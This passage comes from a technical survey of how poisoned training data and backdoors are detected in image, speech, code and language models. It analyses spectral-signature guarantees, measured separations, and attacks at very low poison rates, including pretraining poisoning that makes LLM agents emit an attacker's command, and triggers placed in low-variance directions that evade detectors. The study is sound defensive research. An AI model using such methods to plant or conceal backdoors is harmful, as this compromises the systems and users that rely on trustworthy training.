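Part of the requirement comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It allows 1% of the clean examples to lie more than 10σ from their mean, whereas in a normal distribution 1% lie beyond about 2.6σ. Stronger assumptions about the clean data would therefore allow a much lower threshold.

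They wouldn't remove the other obstacle, which is that the method uses only one direction. Below the separations in the last column, some direction in the clean data can have more variance than the poison adds, and v may point along that direction instead. At about the same separation, the poison moves the mean by σ√ε, roughly the smallest error any mean estimator can guarantee under this variance assumption.

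### The lemma applied to published measurements

Tran and colleagues published enough data on two of their backdoored networks to let us check the lemma's condition. One network was trained with marked airplanes labeled "bird" and the other with marked cars labeled "cat". For each target class, they report how far the mean representation moved when the poison was added, and the three largest singular values before and after. They don't compare these figures with the lemma, so the separations and variances below are calculated from their data.

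They also don't state the poison count for these measurements, but they write that 5% wasn't enough to plant these two backdoors by their standard and that 10% was. They therefore probably added 500 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones. In that case, the poison moves the overall mean by Δ/11, so Δ is 11 times the published shift. If the singular values come from the centered matrix M, the largest variance in any direction is the square of the largest singular value divided by the number of images. For the birds, that is 1194.223²/5,000, or about 285.

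| | Airplanes labeled "bird" | Cars labeled "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in the overall mean | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Separation Δ | 68 | 81 |
| Largest clean spread σ | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Separation in units of σ | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Separation required by the lemma | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Largest clean variance | 285 | 207 |
| Extra variance from the poison | 384 | 539 |
| Largest variance in the combined data | 473 | 645 |

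Neither network meets the lemma's condition. Yet Tran and colleagues' plot of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned examples shows a clear gap between the two groups' scores along the direction of greatest variance. In their CIFAR-10 runs, deleting the highest-scoring images removed most or all of the poisoned images.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so there is no contradiction. In both networks, the poison's extra variance is larger than the clean data's variance in any direction. The combined data also gives a tighter estimate of the alignment than the lemma does. If the poisoned examples are no more spread out than the clean ones, at least 473 − 285 = 188 of the largest variance in the "bird" class must come from the difference between the means. The means are then at least 2.8σ apart along v. The same calculation for the "cat" class gives at least 5.1σ.

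These figures assume that the singular values are those of the centered matrix of representations, as the paper's text says, but the table's caption refers to the covariance matrix. If the caption is right, the values are already variances, and the separations fall to 2.0σ and 2.5σ. The lemma's condition fails under both readings, and by more under this one. But the explanation in terms of extra variance depends on the text being right, because otherwise the poison's contribution would be smaller than the largest clean variance.

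The centered-matrix reading fits the numbers better. On the other reading, the "cat" figures are consistent only if the poisoned cars have at least 4.5 times the largest clean variance. The centered-matrix reading also confirms the poison count, because 250 poisoned airplanes would have added about 767 to the variance, which is more than the largest variance in the combined data.

### When the direction of greatest variance misses the poison

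Using the largest clean spread for σ makes the lemma safe, but it hides the most important reason the method can fail. The clean spread along Δ determines how well the groups can be told apart, but the method must first find Δ, and that depends on how Δ compares with the direction of largest clean spread.

Suppose that clean and poisoned examples both have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 10% of the examples are poisoned, with a mean 5 units from the clean mean in the narrow direction. If both groups are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means would classify more than 99% of each group correctly. But the total variance in the narrow direction is only 3.25, compared with 100 in the wide one. The spectral method uses the direction with the most variance, so it would fail to separate the groups.

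Hayase and colleagues report that poisoned examples in real data often differ from clean ones in low-variance directions. They therefore whiten the data, rescaling it so that the clean examples have the same variance in every direction. In the example, whitening would reduce the variance in the wide direction to 1 and leave 3.25 in the narrow one, so the direction of greatest variance would separate the groups.

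Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples, which the defender has to estimate from data that includes the poison. Hayase and colleagues use a robust estimator whose guarantee assumes that the clean data follows a multidimensional bell curve and requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, far more than a CIFAR-10 class contains. They therefore reduce the representations to fewer dimensions first. Keeping too few dimensions can discard the direction that separates the poison, while keeping too many can cause the covariance estimate to fail.

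Natural groups within a clean class cause a similar problem. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) objected that Tran and colleagues' method assumes a clean class has no such groups. By the covariance formula, if a class consists of two equal groups whose means are a distance g apart, the difference between them adds g²/4 to the variance. To add as much, the poison would have to lie about 1.7g from the clean mean at a poison rate of 10%, and about 5g at 1%. Tran and colleagues' test with cats and dogs in one class shows that the method can work on a mixed class at poison rates of about 5% and 10%, but the same mixture would be a bigger obstacle at smaller rates.

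Another remedy is to score examples along several directions at once. Le and colleagues' results on code models suggest that this helps most at low poison rates. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole dataset and compared scores based on one to three singular vectors with scores based on ten to fifty. With 1% poisoned, the average attack success rate after removal and retraining was 97.8% with fewer vectors and 10.8% with more. The variance argument predicts this, because a smaller group of poisoned examples adds less variance, so its direction should rank lower.

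At 5% and 10% poison, the smaller number of vectors did slightly better, but the differences were within the margins of error. Most attacks at those rates survived either way, with average success rates between 76% and 92%. This need not contradict the lemma, under which more poison is easier to find, because Le and colleagues always deleted 10% or 15% of the data. That is at least ten times the amount of poison at the 1% rate but little or no more than the amount at the 10% rate, where even a fairly accurate detector can leave enough behind to keep the backdoor working.

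### Separation as a premise

The lemma doesn't involve attack success, labels, triggers or the network's predictions. It is therefore consistent with the two-dimensional network that maps marked airplanes onto birds, where the attack always succeeds and Δ is zero. D and W can be any two groups with bounded variance, so the proof would also apply to an unusual breed of bird that makes up a tenth of the "bird" class. The NeurIPS reviewer also pointed out that Tran and colleagues hadn't tested whether harmless outliers would cause errors.

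In their conclusion, Tran and colleagues describe the strong backdoor signal in the representations as an assumption on which they base their use of robust statistics. Khaddaj, Mądry (a co-author of the original paper) and colleagues extend their objection about latent separability to SPECTRE. They add that guarantees in robust statistics depend on knowing something about the clean distribution, and that image datasets have almost no formal description.

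## Measurements of separation in poisoned models

The spectral guarantee assumes a large separation, so only experiments can show whether successful backdoors produce one. Standard attacks on image classifiers usually produce a large separation, often large enough for a detector to remove almost all of the poison. The exceptions are harder to interpret, because a detector can miss poisoned examples that are separable at another layer or with another statistic.

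### Removal tests on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested their method on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, using eight pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They picked four pairs by hand, such as airplanes labeled "bird", and four at random. In each run they added 250 or 500 marked images of one class to the 5,000 clean images of the other. The mark was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, usually with a random color and position.

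In 20 of the 36 runs they list, a single round of removal eliminated every poisoned image. The worst result was for airplanes labeled "bird", where 57 of 250 remained. These are four of the triggers, each at both poison counts:

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Rate for a clean network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
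| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The last column is the share of marked images that a network trained on clean data puts in the target class. In all 36 runs, attack success after retraining was at most 1.5 percentage points above that share.

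Removal worked best on the most successful backdoors. Of the 18 runs with 250 poisoned images, 12 had an attack success rate above 90%, and removal left at most one poisoned image in each. In the other six, it left between 1 and 57. This is what we'd expect if a trigger that controls predictions more strongly also leaves a stronger trace. The run with 57 images left is also a poor counterexample, because its backdoor was well short of Tran and colleagues' threshold for success.

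The pattern held when the poisoned group was a mixture of two classes. In the reverse of their "pets" test, Tran and colleagues labeled marked cats and dogs "automobile". Four of the eight runs had no poisoned images left, and the others had one to six, with more left where the attack was less successful.

These attacks are all quite similar, though. Each uses a small fixed mark, and in the main tests all the poisoned images in a run come from one class. A marked airplane differs from a bird in more than the mark, and the experiments don't include unmarked airplanes labeled "bird", so they can't show how much of the separation is due to the mark. The reported results also come from the most favorable layer, although Tran and colleagues found that many later layers worked and that another network design, VGG, gave similar results.

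The choice of statistic mattered even here. The representations of clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially in length, and their positions along a random direction didn't separate them well either. Tran and colleagues also tried methods from robust optimization, which aims to train accurate models on partly corrupted data, but these didn't reliably find the poisoned images.

### Six standard attacks and four detectors

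Qi and colleagues tested a wider range of triggers, with 150 poisoned examples in each CIFAR-10 training set, or about 3% of the target class. They examined the last representation before the output and trained three networks for each attack. They tested spectral signatures, Chen and colleagues' activation clustering, SPECTRE, and SCAn, which looks for labels whose examples fall into two groups.

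They also calculated a silhouette score, which compares each example's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 0 means the groups overlap, and a score of 1 means they are compact and far apart. Calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The last four columns show the share of poisoned examples that each detector removed.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
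| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Small patch | 99.9% | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Dynamic | Pattern that varies by image | 97.5% | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| CL | Clean-label attack | 93.6% | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| ISSBA | Faint pattern that varies by image | 95.3% | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| TaCT | Works on one source class only | 96.5% | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
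| Blend | Faint picture over the whole image | 89.0% | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from each of the six attacks, including the clean-label one, and only 0.2% of the clean images. All six therefore left a separable trace in the last representation. This is strong evidence that separation isn't limited to small patch triggers.

The other detectors missed many of these traces. ISSBA has a higher silhouette score than TaCT, but activation clustering found none of the ISSBA poisoned examples. Several averages over the three networks are close to one third or two thirds, which suggests that a detector found nearly all the poisoned examples in one or two networks and none in the others. If so, the same attack can be easy or impossible for a detector to find, depending on randomness in training.

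Removing most of the poisoned examples didn't always remove the backdoor. Spectral signatures left about 18 of the Dynamic attack's 150 poisoned examples on average, and the attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time after retraining. In Tran and colleagues' worst run, 57 poisoned examples remained but had almost no effect.

Adding more poison didn't always make spectral signatures more effective. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned samples for ISSBA to 300, the share that spectral signatures removed fell from 63.5% to 19.3%, while SPECTRE still removed 99.7%. A larger poisoned group should add more variance if its separation stays the same, so the representations may have changed.

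SPECTRE was much less reliable on the traffic signs of GTSRB. It removed all the poison from BadNets but none from Blend, Dynamic or TaCT. Spectral signatures removed between 71% and 97.5% of the poison from those three attacks, but also deleted 17.8% of the clean images. SPECTRE deletes examples only from the label it ranks as most suspicious, so it may have chosen the wrong one, in which case its failure is not evidence of how separable the poison was within the target class.

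Qi and colleagues also showed that attacks that poison only the training data can succeed while detectors based on latent separability perform poorly. A linear boundary fitted using labels for which samples were poisoned still partly separated them from the clean samples. However, they fitted and tested the boundary on the same points, which tends to exaggerate a difference, so it's unclear how much of a trace remained.

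### Datasets with more classes

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that more than 73% of the defenses were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. They also ran their own tests on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, spectral signatures with default settings left an average attack success rate of 41.4% when 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned, 63.5% at 1%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%.

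This is weaker evidence against separation than it looks, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If an attacker gives all the poisoned examples the same label, poisoning 0.5% of the dataset already makes them about a third of that label's examples. At 1% they are half, at 5% about 84%, and at 20% about 96%. The spectral method assumes that the poison is a minority. Once it is the majority, the overall mean lies closer to the poisoned examples, and the clean ones get the highest suspicion scores. The method can then delete the wrong group even if the two are perfectly separated.

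The averages also combine several attacks and network designs, and an attack usually succeeds more often with more poison, even without a defense. Abad and colleagues' results are good evidence that default settings don't transfer between datasets, but much weaker evidence about whether poisoned and clean representations overlap.

### Separation at different layers

Most of these studies examine one layer, but in *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared shallow, middle and deep layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They tested BadNets and WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, and varied how the attacker assigned labels. In an all-to-one attack, every poisoned example gets the same label. In an all-to-all attack, images from each class get the label of the next class. In an untargeted attack, the labels are random.

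Poisoned and clean images separated in the shallow and middle layers of models attacked with all-to-all BadNets, but less so in deeper layers. Jebreel and colleagues' GTSRB network showed the same pattern with a patch trigger. All-to-all WaNet produced no evident separation in most layers.

The trigger alone can't explain the WaNet result. When Qi and colleagues plotted the target class for WaNet with 2% of the dataset poisoned, the poisoned and clean images were clearly separate. The difference may come from how the labels were assigned. An all-to-all attack works only if the network recognizes both the trigger and the original class, so the network can't just learn a shortcut from the trigger to one label. However, the two studies used different networks and poison rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

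Hou and colleagues judged separation by eye from two-dimensional t-SNE plots of 2,000 training images, 10% of them poisoned. The t-SNE method keeps nearby points together but distorts larger distances. The images came from the whole training set instead of a single label, so differences between classes could dominate the plots and hide a smaller difference within each class. The plots show that the poisoned images don't form an obvious group, which is much weaker than showing that the clean and poisoned distributions overlap.

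Their own detector suggests that some traces are spread across the network. It takes the most unusual activation from every feature map in every hidden layer, combines these values and looks for a compact cluster. They report that it works against 22 attacks, including all-to-all and untargeted ones. It failed on BAAT, but a method that combines layers can find groups that don't stand out in any single layer.

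### Trigger directions in vision transformers

The evidence that the trigger has a consistent internal effect is especially strong in vision transformers. These networks split an image into patches, compute a vector for each patch, and gather information in a separate summary vector that determines the output. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) analyzed 33 backdoored models with attack success rates of at least 90%. For each layer, they obtained a candidate trigger direction by averaging the difference between the representations of the same images with and without the trigger.

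They tested whether the direction was causal by changing the weights so that the network could no longer write information along it. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. Every attack except Blend on CIFAR-100 ended up with a success rate below 5%. In a separate test, they added the direction to the vectors of clean images at one layer, and the models put 93.7% of those images in the target class.

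In most of these models, a single direction was enough to control the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, so the change probably did not simply damage the network. But Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to find the direction, and they compared each image with its triggered version, not with images from the target class. The direction that controls the output may not be the one that best separates poisoned examples from clean ones with the same label.

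They also tried to detect backdoors without the trigger or any data, by checking whether the weights of early layers lined up unusually well with the output weights for one label. The test easily detected WaNet and BPP, two attacks with subtle triggers. ISSBA was often borderline. The test failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN, although patches were the easiest triggers to detect in Qi and colleagues' training data. A backdoor that is obvious from the poisoned examples can therefore be missed by a test of the weights, and vice versa.

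### Stronger features in speech models

A speech language model connects an audio encoder to a language model so that it can answer questions about a recording. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) poisoned such models using a short typewriter click as the trigger. They attacked four tasks: transcribing speech and identifying the speaker's emotion, gender and age. With their default encoder, the attack success rate was above 93% on all four.

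They then applied activation clustering to the encoder's output. They kept the 20 directions of greatest variance and divided the examples with the attacker's label into two clusters. For transcription and age, which have no fixed classes, they assembled a comparable group. The method didn't isolate the poisoned examples in any of the four tasks. The examples mostly split by the speaker's gender instead. In the age attack, one cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned.

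A low poison rate doesn't explain this. In the emotion attack, Fortier and colleagues poisoned 7.5% of the training examples that weren't already labeled "angry". If the six emotions were about equally common, roughly a quarter of the examples labeled "angry" were poisoned. The model represents many other properties of a recording, and these can produce larger differences between representations than the trigger does. Parekh gave a similar explanation for the spectral probe's poor result on a collapsed model.

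Dividing the examples into four clusters, however, isolated the poison in all four tasks. Since the clustering used the same 20 directions, those directions must have contained enough information to separate the poisoned examples from the rest, even though the poisoned examples often formed no visible cluster in a two-dimensional plot. But Fortier and colleagues found the number four by trial and error, and a defender wouldn't know which cluster to delete.

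### Code models with and without triggers

The weakest results for spectral signatures come from an attack without a trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied models that write code from plain-language descriptions. The poisoned examples kept the same descriptions but replaced safe code with code that did the same job and had a security flaw. Improta measured detection with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged.

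The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, on the CodeT5+ model with 20% of the training examples poisoned. Half of the flagged examples were poisoned, but the method found only a quarter of the poisoned examples. Improta's figures imply that it flagged about 120 of the 1,200 training examples. Since 240 were poisoned, the highest F1 possible with 120 flagged examples was about 0.67. Flagging 120 at random would have given about 0.13, so the method did find some signal on this model.

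On CodeBERT at the same poison rate, F1 was 0.02, so at most about 4 of the 120 flagged examples were poisoned, compared with the 24 expected by chance. The poisoned examples must have had unusually low outlier scores. That is also a statistical difference, but a method that deletes the highest-scoring examples can't use it.

The choice of layer may explain much of the failure. Improta used the output of the encoder, which receives the description but not the code the model is supposed to produce. For a given trained network, two examples with the same description therefore have the same encoder output, even if one is paired with safe code and the other with flawed code. A program that searched the code directly for known security flaws reached an F1 of 0.70 at the same poison rate.

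These results also have limited bearing on successful backdoors. The attack has no separate trigger, and Improta doesn't report how often the poisoned models produced flawed code. The experiment shows that a common detector can miss harmful training examples, but it doesn't show that those examples planted a working backdoor.

Le and colleagues used explicit triggers, and all their attacks had a 100% success rate before removal. The advantage of using more singular vectors at low poison rates partly held in a small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using 50 vectors instead of 10 halved the remaining attack success rate for two kinds of trigger but left it at 100% for the third. All the rates were multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have used very few triggered inputs.

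The attacks all began with the same success rate, so we can compare their traces directly. With 5% of the data poisoned and the usual settings, spectral signatures reduced the success rate to zero for an adaptive trigger, which changes to suit the surrounding code. A fixed trigger still worked 98% of the time, and one that varied by grammatical rules worked every time. So a trigger like the adaptive one, which is meant to be harder for people to notice, can be easier to find in the representations.

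For the trigger based on grammatical rules, different settings reduced the success rate from 100% to 4%. The representations did contain a usable trace, but Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining models and testing them with the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose settings that way.

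## Poison rates too low for robust estimators

In most of the attacks whose traces researchers have measured, at least 1% of the examples a detector examined were poisoned. Backdoors have also worked at extremely low rates, which may be too low for robust estimators to detect the poison. But robust estimators' limit applies to estimating a mean, and poisoned examples that barely affect the mean can still be easy to find.

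### The error radius

The error radius is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee when an attacker has corrupted a share ε of the data. Ordinary sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the error radius doesn't. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, surveys estimators of the mean for n examples in d dimensions. If the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the best of them have an error of order

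σ(√(d/n) + √ε).

With unlimited data the first term disappears and σ√ε remains.

To see where this term comes from, consider a single direction, and suppose the defender assumes only that the clean data has a variance of at most σ². In one scenario, every clean example lies at 0 and an attacker has replaced a share ε of them with points at σ/√ε. In another, there is no attacker, and a share ε of the clean examples lies at σ/√ε naturally. The defender sees the same data either way. Without an attacker, the variance of the clean data is

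ε(1 − ε)(σ/√ε)² = (1 − ε)σ²,

which is within the assumed limit, so the defender can't rule this scenario out. But the clean mean is 0 in one scenario and ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε in the other. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by at least σ√ε/2 in one of them. Diakonikolas and Kane apply the same reasoning to any two clean distributions whose total variation distance is at most ε.

A defender who knows that the clean data follows a bell curve can estimate its mean more accurately than one who knows only that its variance is bounded. A bell curve has almost no examples 10σ from its mean, so a group of 1% at that distance can't be natural. To keep the defender uncertain, the attacker has to make two overlapping bell curves with different means look the same. If the means are a small distance δ apart, the total variation distance between the curves is about 0.4δ/σ. Added points that make up a share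 ε of the data can hide a total variation distance of about ε, so the means can be about 2.5εσ apart and the estimate may be wrong by half that, about 1.25εσ. The error radius is therefore of order εσ. At a poison rate of 1%, this is roughly a tenth of the radius for data with bounded variance.

In intermediate cases, the data have unit variance in every direction and a bounded k-th moment, which limits how common extreme values can be. Diakonikolas and Kane give a radius of order ε^(1−1/k) for such data. This is √ε for k = 2 and approaches ε as k grows.

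### Poisoned groups inside the radius

At poison rate ε, a poisoned group at separation Δ moves the overall mean by εΔ. If the defender assumes only bounded variance, this shift stays within the robust estimator's error radius as long as Δ is below about σ/√ε, which is 10σ at a rate of 1% and 100σ at 0.01%. The separation required by Tran and colleagues' lemma, √6 × σ/√ε, also grows as 1/√ε when the poison rate falls.

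If the clean data is normally distributed, however, the shift εΔ is below εσ only if Δ is below σ, whatever the poison rate. So a low poison rate raises the required separation when the defender knows little about the clean data, but not in general.

Limits on computing time make this somewhat worse for the defender. The Tukey median, a point that is central in every direction, reaches the εσ radius, but no known method computes it in feasible time in high dimensions. Kamath describes a feasible method whose error is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε), and cites evidence that feasible methods can't avoid this factor. Ignoring constants, the factor raises the separation at the edge of the radius to 2.1σ at a poison rate of 1% and 3.0σ at 0.01%, still far below 10σ and 100σ.

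Real representations aren't exactly normal, but they probably don't have the worst shape that a variance limit allows either. The 1/√ε rule therefore limits what a defender can guarantee with few assumptions, but it doesn't predict how any particular network will behave.

### Backdoors from a near-constant poison count

The best evidence that backdoors can work at very low poison rates comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that many tokens per parameter. Each training set included 100,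 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

They counted a backdoor as working if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. They saw no successful attack with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

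If a fixed number k of poisoned examples is enough to implant a backdoor, then the poison rate ε = k/n falls as the dataset size n grows, and the separation at the edge of the bounded-variance radius rises as σ√(n/k). If ε is taken as the poisoned share of tokens, that separation is about 170σ for the smallest model and 790σ for the largest. Language models have no target class in which the poison would make up a larger share, so a detector would have to search the whole training set or group the documents some other way.

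Souly and colleagues got similar results in other settings. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

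Backdoors differ in how many poisoned examples they need. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that use software tools, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when 750 examples were 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports counting poisoned examples instead of measuring their share, but it doesn't show that backdoors succeed at low poison rates. No run had more than 3,181 clean examples, so every successful run had a poison rate of at least 19%.

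Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor planted this way would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor could survive it. They poisoned only the initial training data, then trained the models on clean data to carry out command-line tasks. When they poisoned 0.1% of the 4-billion-parameter model's 100 billion initial training tokens, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary-looking trigger and 10.5% of prompts with a rare string of characters as the trigger. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

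At the lowest poison rate Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005%, the attack success rate was still above zero. That rate amounts to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But a success rate above zero is a much weaker result than a reliable backdoor, and Hu and colleagues trained only one model per setting at the lower rates. Their work shows that some effect of poisoning at a very low rate can survive clean training. Souly and colleagues provide the stronger evidence that a backdoor can be fully effective at such a rate before clean training.

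### A backdoor from one poisoned example

In theory, a single poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear classifiers, linear regression and networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The attacker needs to know some general facts, such as the size of the training set, the largest size an input can have and the learning algorithm, but doesn't need to see any clean training examples. With high probability, the trained model then gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs. The theorem for networks assumes very wide layers whose weights change little from their random starting values.

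One poisoned example among 50,000 is a poison rate of 0.002%, and it would stay inside the bounded-variance radius at any separation below about 224σ. But the proof for a linear classifier requires an example outside that radius, with a length that grows with the size of the training set. With 50,000 inputs of 3,072 numbers each (the size of CIFAR-10), a 95% guarantee requires a length more than 4,000 times that of the longest clean input. No valid image could be that long, because pixel values have a maximum.

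Such an example would also be easy to find. The spread of the clean data, σ, can't exceed the length of the longest clean input, so the poisoned example would be thousands of σ from the clean mean. It would add more than 300σ² to the variance in its direction, and the direction of greatest variance would point almost straight at it. The theorem proves that one example can plant a backdoor, but not that it can do so without leaving a spectral trace.

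In Peinemann and colleagues' experiments on seven datasets, much shorter poisoned examples were enough. On three, including CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one, and triggered inputs still received the attacker's output. A single example of ordinary length adds almost nothing to the variance of 50,000 images, so a search for the direction of greatest variance would miss it. A different test might catch it, because a vector of ordinary length can still point in a direction where clean examples hardly vary. On CIFAR-10, the change that activated the backdoor after training was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so triggered inputs would be easy to spot.

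Peinemann and colleagues state explicitly that they don't analyze detectability, and they leave the question to future work.

### Finding poison that barely moves the mean

A robust mean estimator can fail to remove poisoned examples that still matter to a backdoor defender. The spectral filter, a common method that Kamath describes, repeatedly removes points that lie too far out along the direction of greatest variance and stops once that variance is close to what clean data should have.

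For normal data with unit variance, Kamath's filter tolerates excess variance of order ε log(1/ε), which is about 0.046 at a poison rate of 1%, ignoring constants. A poisoned group 2σ from the clean mean adds about 0.040 to the variance, so the filter can stop without removing any of the poisoned examples.

But poison that barely moves the mean can also be easy to find. Suppose 50 poisoned examples lie 8σ from the mean of 5,000 clean ones, and both groups follow bell curves with spread σ. The poison moves the mean by about 0.08σ, which is inside the bounded-variance radius of 0.1σ. Yet a threshold halfway between the groups would catch almost every poisoned example and, on average, flag less than one clean example. The shift falls inside the radius only because the radius allows for clean data that could naturally include such a group. If a defender knows that the clean data contains no such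 group, the small shift in the mean doesn't prevent detection.

Diakonikolas and Kane point out that outliers scattered in random directions, at the same distance from the mean as typical clean points, may be statistically indistinguishable from clean data. This limit on detection doesn't depend on the poison rate. It applies to a successful backdoor only if the poisoned examples can teach the network a common trigger without having a common direction in its representations.

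Souly and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference. The poisoned documents for their gibberish backdoor contain long stretches of random tokens. A filter that scored each document separately for unusual text could plausibly find them whether they were one in a thousand or one in a billion, although at the lower rate, false alarms would far outnumber correct detections even if the filter wrongly flagged only a small share of clean documents.

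### An observer who knows both distributions

Pichler and colleagues calculate how well an ideal observer can detect poison in a dataset as a whole. The observer receives N examples and knows the clean distribution P₀ and the poisoned distribution P_b exactly. With equal odds, the dataset is either entirely clean or comes from a mixture in which each example is poisoned with probability γ. The observer has to decide which, and errs with probability of at least

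½ − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b).

Here γ is the poisoned share of the dataset, so γN is the expected poison count. One draw from the poisoned mixture differs from a clean draw by a total variation distance of γ · TV(P₀, P_b), and N independent draws increase that distance by at most a factor of N, which gives a bound of γN · TV(P₀, P_b). Adding clean data while keeping the poison count fixed lowers γ but leaves this bound unchanged. The ideal observer, like the attacks on language models, depends more on the poison count than on the poison rate.

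The bound is useful only when γN · TV is below 1. With five poisoned examples and a total variation distance of 0.02, the observer's error is at least 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But if the trigger never occurs in clean data, the total variation distance is 1, and the bound is negative whenever the expected number of poisoned examples exceeds one. The exact error is then easier to calculate.

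Take N = 50,000 and γ = 0.01%, which gives five expected poisoned examples. The observer looks for the trigger and calls the dataset poisoned if it appears anywhere. There are no false alarms, because clean data never contains the trigger. The observer makes a mistake only if the poisoned source happens to produce no poisoned examples, which has a probability of

(1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 0.67%.

Since only half of the datasets come from that source, the overall error is about 0.3%, and the errors occur only when there is no poisoned example to find. If all five poisoned examples had the same CIFAR-10 label, they would make up about 0.1% of the examples with that label, and Tran and colleagues' lemma would require a separation of 77σ. The ideal observer doesn't need that separation because one visible trigger is enough to detect the poisoning.

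A successful attack also limits how hard a poisoned dataset can be for this observer to detect. Suppose someone trains a network on the dataset, puts the trigger on a random test image, and calls the dataset poisoned if the network outputs the target class. For the airplanes labeled "bird", Tran and colleagues' network output the target class 89.8% of the time after training on poisoned data, and a clean network did so 1.2% of the time. The test would therefore err in about 5.7% of cases, the average of its 10.2% miss rate and 1.2% false-alarm rate. An ideal observer can do at least as well, so no successful attack can make poisoned and clean datasets indistinguishable, however low its poison rate.

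This comes close to proving that successful backdoors leave traces, but only for an observer who already has the trigger and the target class. It also shows only whether the dataset is poisoned, not which examples are. Under Pichler and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, the worst-case error for an observer who does not know the attack can be as high as that of a coin toss.

### Triggers in low-variance directions

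Some triggers are both effective and hard for the spectral method to find. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study attacks that shift an input by a fixed vector and change its label. They prove that if the clean data in each of two classes is normally distributed, a trigger of a given length minimizes the model's error on both clean and triggered inputs when it points in the direction where the clean data varies least. The length required for success grows only with the square root of log n, and if the clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, a shift of any size in that direction works. The result also applies when the inputs are representations.

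A shift of a given length covers more standard deviations in a low-variance direction than in a high-variance one, so the poisoned examples overlap less with the clean ones. The model can then fit both groups without compromising on either. The direction that is best for the attacker is therefore also the one in which an ideal observer could most easily separate the groups. Only a detector that ranks directions by total variance would find it hard to detect.

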